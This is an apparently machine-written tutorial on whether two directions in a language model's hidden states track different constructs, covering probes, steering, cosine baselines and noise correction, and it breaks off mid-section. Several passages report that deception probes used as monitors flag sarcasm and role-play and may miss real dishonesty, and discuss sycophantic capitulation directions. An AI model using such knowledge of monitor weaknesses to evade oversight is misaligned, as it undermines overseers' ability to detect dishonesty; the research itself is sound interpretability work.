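# What shows that two directions in a language model track different constructs

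## What is a direction, and what would it mean for two of them to track different things?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability research studies what happens inside the network between the input and the prediction, and one of its most common tools is the direction. A direction is a line through the space of the model's internal activity along which some property, such as the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request, appears to vary. Researchers use directions both to detect a property and to change it, and they usually name a direction after the property they had in mind when they built it.

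The method spread quickly after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in each of 13 open chat models to one direction. Researchers have now published directions for honesty, confidence, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy) and many other properties. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) alone built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts. With so many named directions, it matters whether two of them track different properties and what evidence could show that they do.

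### Hidden states and the linear representation hypothesis

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called its input embedding. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total for the token, which starts as the input embedding. The hidden state is this total after a given layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). It is a vector of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions.

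A single number in this vector may not mean anything to a person. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the space instead. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of the idea's appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that the same direction separates male words from female words throughout the vocabulary. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features this way, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues point out that success with one feature in one model is little evidence about other features or other models.

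Their survey also describes a small model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear classifiers trained to read from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Classifiers for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%, which shows that the hidden states encoded the pieces linearly, but by whose they were rather than by color.

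### How researchers obtain a direction and use it

To build a direction, a researcher collects examples that have a property and examples that lack it, runs both sets through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, set out the two standard estimators. The difference in means subtracts the average hidden state of the examples without the property, μ₀, from the average of those with it, μ₁, and scales the result to length 1:

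d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes the probability of the property as σ(w·h + b). Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The dot product w·h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the direction is w scaled to length 1. The dot product of a hidden state with a direction is called a reading, and it measures how far the state extends along that direction.

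As a toy example, suppose a sentence's hidden state has only three numbers. Truth adds 2 to the first, length adds 4 to both the first and the second, and the third stays at zero.

| Sentence | Hidden state | Reading along (1, 0, 0) | Reading along (0.71, −0.71, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (6, 4, 0) | 6 | 1.41 |
| True, short | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| False, long | (4, 4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| False, short | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

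The true sentences average (4, 2, 0) and the false ones (2, 2, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0) when scaled to unit length. The short true sentence still scores below the long false one on this direction, because sentence length also affects the first number. A linear probe gives (0.71, −0.71, 0), which works better because it subtracts the second number from the first and so cancels out sentence length.

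AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table contains four pairs of one true and one false sentence. The difference in means ranks three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the probe ranks all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy requires a threshold, which different kinds of probe would not share.

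The cosine compares the directions themselves. For two vectors of length 1, it is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The two directions in the table have a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45 degrees, even though both come from the same four sentences and the same labels.

Researchers can also change the hidden state along a direction while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the state. Adding two units of (1, 0, 0) to the state of the long false sentence, (4, 4, 0), gives (6, 4, 0), the state of the long true one. Adding 1.41 units of the probe's direction instead gives (5, 3, 0). The probe scores this state as highly as that of a true sentence, but no sentence in the table has it. Ablation removes the component along a direction d, giving h′ = h − (d·h)d. After ablation of (1, 0, 0), both long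 sentences have the state (0, 4, 0), so no later layer could separate the true one from the false one.

The two estimators differ in a similar way in real models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from a probe-like one to the difference in means, on true and false answers and on positive and negative reviews. In all three models, the best direction for reading had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means.

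### Constructs, scores and names

Suppose the researcher had collected only the long true sentence and the short false one. The difference in means would be (6, 4, 0), which responds mostly to length, but the researcher would still call it the truth direction.

Psychologists have long dealt with this kind of mistake. They call the property that a measurement is supposed to capture a construct, as distinct from the score the measurement produces. Two questionnaires with different questions can measure the same construct. *Welcome to the jangle (fallacy)* compared a questionnaire on anxiety about statistics with one on anxiety about mathematics. Overall scores correlated at 0.68 to 0.85, and neither factor analysis nor a test of what the scores predict gave much reason to treat the two anxieties as separate. Questionnaires can also measure different constructs despite sharing questions. *Semantic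 embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* reports 3,785 pairs of personality scales that share one to three questions but don't appear to measure the same construct, and seven pairs that appear to measure the same construct but share no questions. A shared name is also poor evidence that two tests measure the same construct. According to *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, one database contains 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale".

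Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, found a close parallel in language models. They made one steering vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between hidden states under an instruction to apply that theory and hidden states under a neutral instruction. They scored how well the models' answers to new moral dilemmas fit each theory. A written instruction to apply one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, but the two vectors had similar effects on both scores. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, and the part that distinguished Kantian ethics from utilitarianism made up only 5–8% of its squared length.

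### Four claims that two directions are different

A researcher who reports that two directions are different may mean any of the following:

- The vectors differ: their cosine is clearly below 1.
- They carry different information about inputs, so that the reading along one does not reveal the reading along the other.
- They do different things when someone steers along them or ablates them.
- They correspond to different constructs, such as honesty and confidence.

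Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Different vectors can carry the same information. In the toy example, if the model wrote a copy of the first number into the third, the perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would give identical readings for every sentence. Noise can have a similar but milder effect. Scherbakov and colleagues took differences in means between stories that illustrate a concept and stories that illustrate its opposite. Two vectors from separate samples of eight stories per side had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47, yet vectors of this kind sorted new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93. Splitting the full set of 1,000 stories per side in half produced two vectors with a cosine above 0.99, so the small samples had evidently given rough estimates of one direction.

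Two directions can carry different information without having different effects, because later layers may ignore information that a probe can read. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a representation that is readable but unused "epiphenomenal". *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied exchanges in which a model answers a factual question correctly and the user then objects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found a direction that separated the cases where the model switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept its answer, with an AUROC of 0.71, clearly better than the same procedure achieved on shuffled labels. Ablating the direction changed the rate of switching by +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to +4.8. Ablating a direction unrelated to capitulation would have given much the same result. In Qwen2.5-7B,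 however, where the AUROC was 0.78, ablation lowered the rate by 4.8 points, or roughly a quarter.

Two directions can also have different effects while tracking the same construct. Sadeghi and Becker derived both their best truth probe and their difference in means from the same set of true and false answers. They steered with each, at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the true answer. The probe produced only 21–64% of the shift that the difference in means did. This probably doesn't mean that the two directions track separate kinds of truth. The toy example suggests instead that the probe's direction partly depends on whatever it has to cancel out. For positive and negative reviews, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, so the gap varies by concept.

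The direction for a single construct can also differ between contexts. Karlekar and colleagues note that a direction found in one setting, such as plainly worded harmful requests, often fails in another, such as harmful requests in the form of role-play. They allow that the direction may track something that merely accompanied harm in the first setting, or that the model may encode harm differently in the two settings, in which case there are two directions for one construct.

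Whether two directions have different effects may depend on which behaviour the researcher measures. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B toward deception, in one set of role-play scenarios the model's verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive shifted by about a third of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. Deceptiveness ratings of the model's own replies changed by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

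Researchers who compare directions are usually interested in constructs, and constructs also matter in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that developers want probes as monitors because monitors that read a model's text can add considerable delay and computation. But a probe meant to detect dishonesty is of limited use if it responds to something else. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing deception probes on harmless material that resembles deception: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and an actor reciting a scripted excuse. The probes flagged 87–100% of these examples as deceptive. They made far fewer errors on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, flagging fewer than 36%. Gupta and colleagues infer that the probes respond to role-play, factual error or deception as a topic, and caution that other probes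 may behave differently. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer probes with much broader training data detect knowing falsehoods well. "Deception" may also cover several constructs, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues, because matching probes to particular types of deception produced larger gains.

If two random vectors in several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, how much does a cosine near zero establish? What would show that a probe responds to honesty and not to something that tends to accompany it? If removing or adding one direction changes one behaviour but not another, what can we conclude about the constructs behind those behaviours?

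## What does a cosine near zero show?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every pair of random directions is close to perpendicular and so has a cosine near zero. This is rare for random lines on a sheet of paper. Researchers often present a cosine near zero as evidence that two directions represent different things, but judging a cosine requires a null baseline, which is the distribution of a statistic when the claimed relation is absent.

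### The cosine between random vectors

If two vectors of length 1 point in independent random directions in d dimensions, their cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can place the first vector along the first axis. The cosine then equals the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d entries sum to 1 and have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since the mean is 0, 1/d is also the variance, which makes the standard deviation 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives essentially this derivation for 384 dimensions.

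Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, give the full density of the cosine z:

f(z) = [Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2))] · (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), for z between −1 and 1

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, and the bracket only makes the total probability equal 1. The exponent determines the shape. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine is equally likely. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is 2,046.5, and the density falls quickly as z moves away from zero. For large d, the distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d.

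With d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.0156. Three example cosines compare with it as follows:

| Cosine | Angle | Standard deviations from zero | Random pairs at least this far from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 88.3° | 1.9 | about 5.5% |
| 0.16 | 80.8° | 10.2 | about 1 in 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | 60° | 32 | fewer than 1 in 10²⁵⁰ |

A cosine of 0.03 can easily arise by chance, but one of 0.16 almost never does, even though its angle of 81 degrees is still close to a right angle. A cosine far outside the range of chance can still be small. The squared cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, which is only 2.6% for a cosine of 0.16 and 25% for 0.5.

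Current papers routinely use this baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the text and image vectors for the same concept in three models that generate both. It puts the random standard deviation at 0.014–0.018, depending on the model, and counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations. The baseline suits this comparison because the aim is to find out whether the two vectors are related at all.

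A cosine well above zero shows that two directions are more aligned than chance would predict, but not much more. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors built from different kinds of cue in the prompt. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosines of 0.30–0.64 with each other, at least 15 standard deviations above zero, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

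### Perpendicular directions can give related readings

A cosine inside the random range means only that the test did not detect a relation between the vectors. One may still exist, and the test doesn't measure constructs.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, come close to equating a cosine near zero with unrelated attributes. They trained linear probes to read properties of chemical elements, such as atomic number, atomic mass and group, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B, and computed the cosines between the probes' weight vectors at each of 80 layers. For comparison, they sampled random vectors in about 8,000 dimensions. In that space, 99.9% of cosines fall within ±0.036, and they called these limits "unrelated boundaries". The probes' cosines rose in the middle layers and fell in the later ones, which Lei and Cooper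 interpreted as the model separating the attributes.

But atomic number and atomic mass rise almost together through the periodic table, so an accurate reading of one largely reveals the other, whatever the angle between the probes. Lei and Cooper provide better evidence for separation in a different experiment. They trained probes to read an element's group from prompts that asked about its atomic number. These did as well as probes trained on prompts about the group itself until the later layers, where they became much worse. That result concerns the information in the hidden states, which the cosine between two probes doesn't measure.

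For two directions u and v, the covariance of the readings is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Σ records how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. If the states vary equally in every direction, the correlation between the readings equals the cosine between u and v. Otherwise the correlation and the cosine can differ greatly.

For example, suppose that hidden states have three independent entries, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The directions (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3 are perpendicular, but their readings have variances of 12 and 45 and a covariance of 22, so they correlate at 0.95. Both directions have a component along the first entry, which accounts for most of the variance in both readings. The cosine and the correlation can also have opposite signs. The directions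 (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine of +0.28, but their readings correlate at −0.97.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found this kind of mismatch in real models. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. A probe for a four-option question has four weight vectors. Only the differences between them affect which option the probe predicts, so each probe defines a three-dimensional subspace rather than a single direction.

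Principal angles extend the cosine to subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. Park and colleagues averaged the angles and, for a baseline, did the same with 100 pairs of random subspaces. The random average was about 88.7 degrees, slightly below 90 because each step selects the smallest remaining angle.

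In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the subspaces for the correct option and the chosen option were 60–80 degrees apart. In the late layers the angle rose to nearly 90 degrees, about the same as for random subspaces. Park and colleagues projected the hidden states onto each subspace and compared the projections with centered kernel alignment (CKA). This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when examples that lie close together in one projection also lie close together in the other. It was 0.4–0.8 at the late layers where they later intervened, compared with at most about 0.2 for a random subspace. So the projections were related even though the subspaces were nearly perpendicular. Park and colleagues attribute this to the uneven spread of the hidden states, as in the three-entry example.

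The correct answer and the model's answer are different constructs, but the clearest evidence of this is behavioural. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe for the correct option agreed with Llama's own choice only 62% of the time. Across eight benchmarks, the angle between the two directions tended to be larger where the probe and the model disagreed more often. The rank correlation was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, though the Qwen result could be chance. Comparing angles across cases may be more informative than checking whether a single angle is near 90 degrees.

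### Is distinctness the default?

Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the geometry of random vectors. Levin argues that in a symbolic system someone has to declare two variables distinct, whereas random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, so "distinctness comes for free" and a model only has to learn connections. On this view, a sizeable cosine is informative because it departs from the default of independence.

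Levin is right about sizeable cosines, at least in ruling out chance, since random vectors in 4,096 dimensions practically never reach 0.16. But a cosine near zero is little evidence that two directions are distinct, because nearly all pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular by default. Levin also writes that perpendicular representations vary "entirely independently", which is true only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions.

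Levin concedes that real embedding spaces don't exactly satisfy the mathematical assumptions, but says random pairs are still nearly perpendicular in practice. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports measurements that fit this poorly. Luisto computed the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in 13 language models. The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT. Both models have 768 dimensions, where cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.036. The average varied widely between models, and in RoBERTa-base it was only 0.02.

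These figures don't carry over directly to concept directions. Embeddings can have a high average cosine because they all share a large component, and a difference in means cancels any component that its two sets of examples share. But the figures show that vectors inside a trained model needn't behave like random ones.

### Hidden states fill the space unevenly

A hidden state has thousands of entries, but most of its variation may lie along far fewer directions. The participation ratio measures how many. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the hidden states along its principal components. Then:

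PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains the participation ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. It equals d if the states vary equally in all d dimensions and 1 if they vary along a single line. In the three-entry example, the variances are 100, 1 and 1, so the participation ratio is 102²/10,002, or 1.04, and the three-dimensional space behaves almost as though it had one dimension.

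The unevenness varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. In other models, such as Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds of components to account for that much variance at any depth.

Uneven variation changes the cosine that chance produces. If x and y are independent random vectors with mean zero and the same covariance as the hidden states, (x·y)² averages Σλᵢ², and each vector's squared length averages Σλᵢ. When no small group of components dominates, the lengths vary little, and the root-mean-square cosine is about √(Σλᵢ²)/Σλᵢ. This equals 1/√PR, the formula for fully random vectors with the participation ratio in place of d. If one component holds half the variance and the rest is spread thinly, the lengths vary too much for this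 approximation, but a direct calculation gives about 0.34, so a cosine of 0.16 would be unremarkable in such a model.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured a chance baseline for cosines in Llama. The paper examines cases in which a layer's contribution to the hidden state points against the previous layer's, defined as a cosine below −0.1. A single layer's contributions cluster in about 500–800 of the 4,096 dimensions. For the baseline, the paper compared the contributions of adjacent layers on different tokens, where no correction could take place. The cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, as expected for random vectors in about 940 dimensions. The −0.1 cutoff is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, whereas it would be more than six for random vectors in all 4,096 dimensions.

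The rest of the network also uses the space unevenly. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) disturbed hidden states along the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive, and along directions perpendicular to those. Disturbances along the sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more damage at almost every layer. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but remained far below the width of the model. Two directions that both strongly affect the output must lie largely within this small part of the space, so we should expect larger cosines between them than between vectors drawn from the whole space.

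### How similar are the directions of named concepts?

Researchers usually compare directions for named properties, such as honesty and confidence, and these may be more similar to each other than arbitrary directions are. Researchers can check this with the 1,036 story-based concept vectors from Scherbakov and colleagues.

Scherbakov and colleagues scaled the vectors from layer 25 of Qwen3-8B to length 1 and stacked them into a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, or modes. Applying the participation ratio to these values gave 10.3 effective modes, but the vectors also extend beyond ten dimensions. Four modes account for half of the total squared length, six for 64% and 46 for 90%.

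The largest mode accounts for 23.8% of the total and is roughly good versus bad, with "earning trust" toward one end and "exploitation" toward the other. The next modes concern order and boundaries, authenticity, influence and status, epistemic humility, and tradition. The same six modes appear in Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. To check the largest mode against outside data, Scherbakov and colleagues built a direction from five-star and one-star product reviews. This direction had a cosine of about 0.3 with the average of all the concept vectors, and that average closely follows the largest mode.

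The number of effective modes determines the typical cosine in the set. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report that figure, but it follows from theirs. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) writes the participation ratio of a matrix with singular values σᵢ as:

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

Suppose the matrix V has n rows, each a concept vector of length 1. The entries of VVᵀ are the cosines between all pairs of concepts, and its eigenvalues are the σᵢ². Each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries sum to n, and hence Σσᵢ² = n. The sum of the squares of all the entries is Σσᵢ⁴. Therefore:

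average squared cosine = Σσᵢ⁴ / n² = 1/PR = 1/10.3 ≈ 0.097

The root-mean-square cosine is the square root of this, about 0.31. Excluding each vector's cosine with itself doesn't change the value at two decimal places. Random vectors in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions would have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0156, so the typical cosine between two named concepts is about twenty times as large.

In random subsets of the concepts, the average cosine is only about 0.07 because positive and negative values mostly cancel. The sign of a cosine depends on which of each concept's two poles the researchers listed first, so the squared cosine is a better guide to how much two concepts share.

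This reference changes the meaning of the three example cosines. A cosine of 0.16 is ten standard deviations from zero for random vectors but only about half the typical size for named concepts. It is close to 0.163, the median cosine between "warmth" and the other 1,035 concepts. A cosine of 0.5 is large but not extreme. Pairs within a group of concepts about asking and clarifying average about 0.5, and pairs within a group about honesty and owning up average 0.65. Warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, and even they were still distinguishable in split-half tests.

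A cosine of 0.03 is ordinary for random vectors but low for named concepts. If the cosines in the set were roughly normally distributed, only about 8% of pairs would lie within 0.03 of zero, compared with about 94% of random pairs. The true share could well be different, since the published figures don't give the shape of the distribution. Still, Levin's background of independence doesn't describe this set, where concepts usually overlap somewhat. A cosine near zero is therefore some evidence that the two concepts don't share the good-versus-bad component, or whatever else makes most of the vectors alike.

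Two directions can have a cosine of zero and still share components, because overlaps can cancel. Suppose two unit vectors each have a component of 0.5 along the good-versus-bad mode, while along the order mode one has 0.5 and the other has −0.5. The first overlap adds 0.25 to the cosine and the second subtracts 0.25. If the vectors have nothing else in common, the cosine is zero, even though half of each one's squared length lies in these two modes.

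The figure of 0.31 also depends on the set of concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues chose concepts relevant to AI safety, and many of their pairs contrast a good trait with a bad one, which probably strengthens the largest mode. A list of chemical elements or programming languages might well give a lower figure. Linear probes might too, because a probe can subtract out a component that two difference-in-means directions would share.

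### Choosing a baseline

Researchers can compare a cosine with at least four baselines, and the right one depends on the claim.

| Baseline | Typical cosine | What a comparison can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions | Whether the vectors have any relation |
| Random vectors with the hidden states' covariance | about 1/√PR; 0.033 for layer contributions in Llama | Whether they are more alike than the uneven spread of the states would make them |
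| Directions fitted to shuffled labels | depends on the data and the method | Whether the labels are responsible for the similarity |
| Directions for many other named concepts | about 0.31 for the story vectors | Whether the two concepts are unusually similar or dissimilar |

Random vectors are the easiest to use because they require only the dimension d, but they are the least realistic. Random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states correct for the states' uneven spread, but not for how the researcher selected examples or fitted the directions.

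Shuffling the labels deals with both. The researcher keeps the hidden states, randomly reassigns the labels, fits the directions again by the same method and records the cosine. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of cosines for meaningless labels. Huang and colleagues used a version of this test on search systems that represent each passage of text as a vector of 768 numbers, to see whether the direction from human-written to AI-written passages aligned with the direction from irrelevant to relevant ones. They first compared their cosines with those between random vectors, for which three standard deviations is 0.108, but called this an idealized reference because real embeddings are not spread evenly across directions.

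They then randomly flipped the sign of the difference between each human-written passage and its AI-written counterpart, which amounts to swapping the two labels. After each round of flips, they averaged the differences again and recomputed the cosine with the unchanged relevance direction. This preserved the length of every difference, the pairing of the passages and the unevenness of the space, and removed only the consistent orientation from human to AI. The results of 1,000 rounds supported their original conclusion that the directions align.

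Shuffling can also expose similarity that comes from how a researcher constructs the directions. Suppose two directions are made by subtracting the same neutral average N from two other averages, A and B, and that all three scatter independently and equally around a common point. The differences A − N and B − N both contain −N, so their dot product is about half their squared length and their cosine is about 0.5, even though A and B are unrelated. Xu and Sun's vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics have this form, with a neutral instruction as N, so a cosine well above zero between such vectors is unsurprising. Larger samples reduce the random scatter, but both directions still contain whatever distinguishes the neutral examples from both other sets.

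The way directions are constructed can also push their cosines below zero. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* notes that three vectors of similar length that sum to roughly zero are about 120 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of about −0.5. Subtracting the overall average from the averages of three equally large groups, such as honest, mistaken and deceptive answers, produces vectors that sum to zero. If these vectors are also similar in length, the right baseline is about −0.5, and a cosine near zero between two of them would suggest similarity.

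For a claim about constructs, the most useful comparison is with the cosines between directions for other pairs of named concepts, because these show how similar the directions for two different properties usually are. Researchers need to build these directions by the same method and at the same layer as the pair in question. It is safer to report that pair's cosine as a percentile among many such pairs than as a number of standard deviations, since the cosines may not be normally distributed.

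None of the four baselines shows how large the cosine would be if both directions tracked the same construct. A cosine of 0.03 between honesty and confidence would be good evidence that the directions differ by more than estimation error if two independently estimated honesty directions usually had a cosine of 0.9, but very weak evidence if their cosine was often only 0.1.

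## How far does the cosine depend on the method and on noise?

The expected cosine between two directions for the same construct depends partly on how many examples are used to compute each direction, the formula used to compute it, and the coordinates in which the model stores its hidden states.

### Noise pulls cosines toward zero

The eight-story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues had a cosine of only 0.39–0.47 with a second estimate of the same concept, which is an angle of 62–67 degrees. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93, and the median AUROC on new stories reached 0.985–0.997.

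To see why small samples lower the cosine, write an estimated direction as s + e. Here s is the difference in means that an unlimited supply of stories would give, and e is the sampling error. In thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to s, unless a few components dominate them. The dot product of two estimates is therefore close to ‖s‖², just as it would be without the errors. But the errors do make both vectors longer, because the squared length of s + e is about ‖s‖² + ‖e‖². Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives the expected cosine between two estimates, which is the reliability of the direction:

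r = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²)

When a vector's reliability is 0.45, its error has more squared length than its signal. The vector can still classify well because most of the error lies in directions along which the two kinds of story don't differ. This error makes the readings noisier but leaves the gap between the two averages almost unchanged.

Doubling the number of stories halves ‖e‖². This leads to a formula that psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they make it m times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula:

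r_m = m·r / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

From 8 to 128 stories, m is 16, and the formula predicts a rise from 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues observed. For 500 stories per side it predicts about 0.98, but they observed 0.994–0.995. The larger samples kept each story with its counterpart, which had the same premise and characters, while the smaller samples drew the two sides independently. Pairing probably explains the higher figure, because whatever the two stories shared cancelled out. If so, it removed about three quarters of the error's squared length.

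Reliability also varies between concepts. Vectors converged more slowly when the stories on the two sides used similar words. The pairs "truthfulness versus lying" and "loyalty versus betrayal" were among the slowest 5% of the 1,036 pairs to converge in all three models. Honesty directions from small samples are therefore especially likely to have low cosines, including with each other.

### Correcting for noise

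The same reasoning applies to directions for two different concepts. Independent errors leave their dot product roughly unchanged but lengthen both vectors, so the observed cosine is the true one multiplied by √(r₁·r₂). Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation, and they correct for it by dividing:

corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁·r₂)

Suppose two directions have an observed cosine of 0.36 and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. Dividing 0.36 by the square root of 0.45 × 0.40, which is 0.42, gives a corrected cosine of about 0.85. The estimated directions are 69 degrees apart, but the directions that unlimited data would give are only about 32 degrees apart. Even if the two concepts were identical, the expected cosine would be only 0.42.

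Noise is a less convincing explanation for a cosine very close to zero. With the same reliabilities, an observed cosine of 0.03 rises only to 0.07 when corrected for noise. For the corrected cosine to reach 0.6, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.05, meaning the estimates were almost entirely error.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two directions are independent, which isn't true if both directions use the same neutral examples. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the data and comparing the first direction from one half with the second direction from the other. The reliabilities must also match the amount of data used to build the directions being compared. Comparing two halves of a dataset gives the reliability of a direction built from half the data, and the Spearman–Brown formula with m = 2 converts it to the reliability for the full set. When reliabilities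 are very low, the corrected value becomes unstable and can exceed 1.

Dividing by the reliabilities corrects only for sampling error in the choice of examples, not for features that all the examples share. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write their stories. When they built one vector from each model's stories, the median cosine between the two was about 0.87, or roughly 30 degrees, whereas sampling error alone would have left it at about 0.99. Vectors from one model's stories still sorted the other model's stories almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 0.993–0.998. Changing the genre had a smaller effect, with a median cosine of 0.91–0.92, and changing the prompt around the same stories also changed the vectors somewhat.

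Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall. Agreement between directions built for the same construct from independently designed datasets is therefore a better baseline for claims about constructs than agreement between two halves of one dataset.

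### Close directions can still be distinct

A high cosine doesn't prove that two directions are the same. The warmth and empathy vectors have a cosine of 0.943, which still leaves them 19 degrees apart. To test whether sampling error could explain such gaps, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into two halves of 500 and built a vector from each. They estimated the noise from the agreement between the two halves, corrected to the full sample size. They then measured the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour, always taking the two vectors from different halves so that shared error couldn't make them look more alike.

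For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the noise, with both measured as the sine of an angle. The median reliability implies that two estimates of one concept from 1,000 stories per side would be about 4 degrees apart.

The vectors for warmth and empathy therefore differ by more than sampling error. But they are only 19 degrees apart, and changing the writer moved the typical concept's vector by roughly 30 degrees. The two vectors could still differ after such a change if both moved the same way. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two concepts across writers as well as across halves.

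### One concept can have two directions

In the toy example of true and false sentences, the probe and the difference in means pointed in different directions because the probe cancelled out sentence length. More data wouldn't remove such a gap. One standard probe, the Fisher discriminant, multiplies the difference in means, Δμ, by the inverse of Σ_W, the covariance of the hidden states among examples with the same label:

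w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples with the same label already differ a lot.

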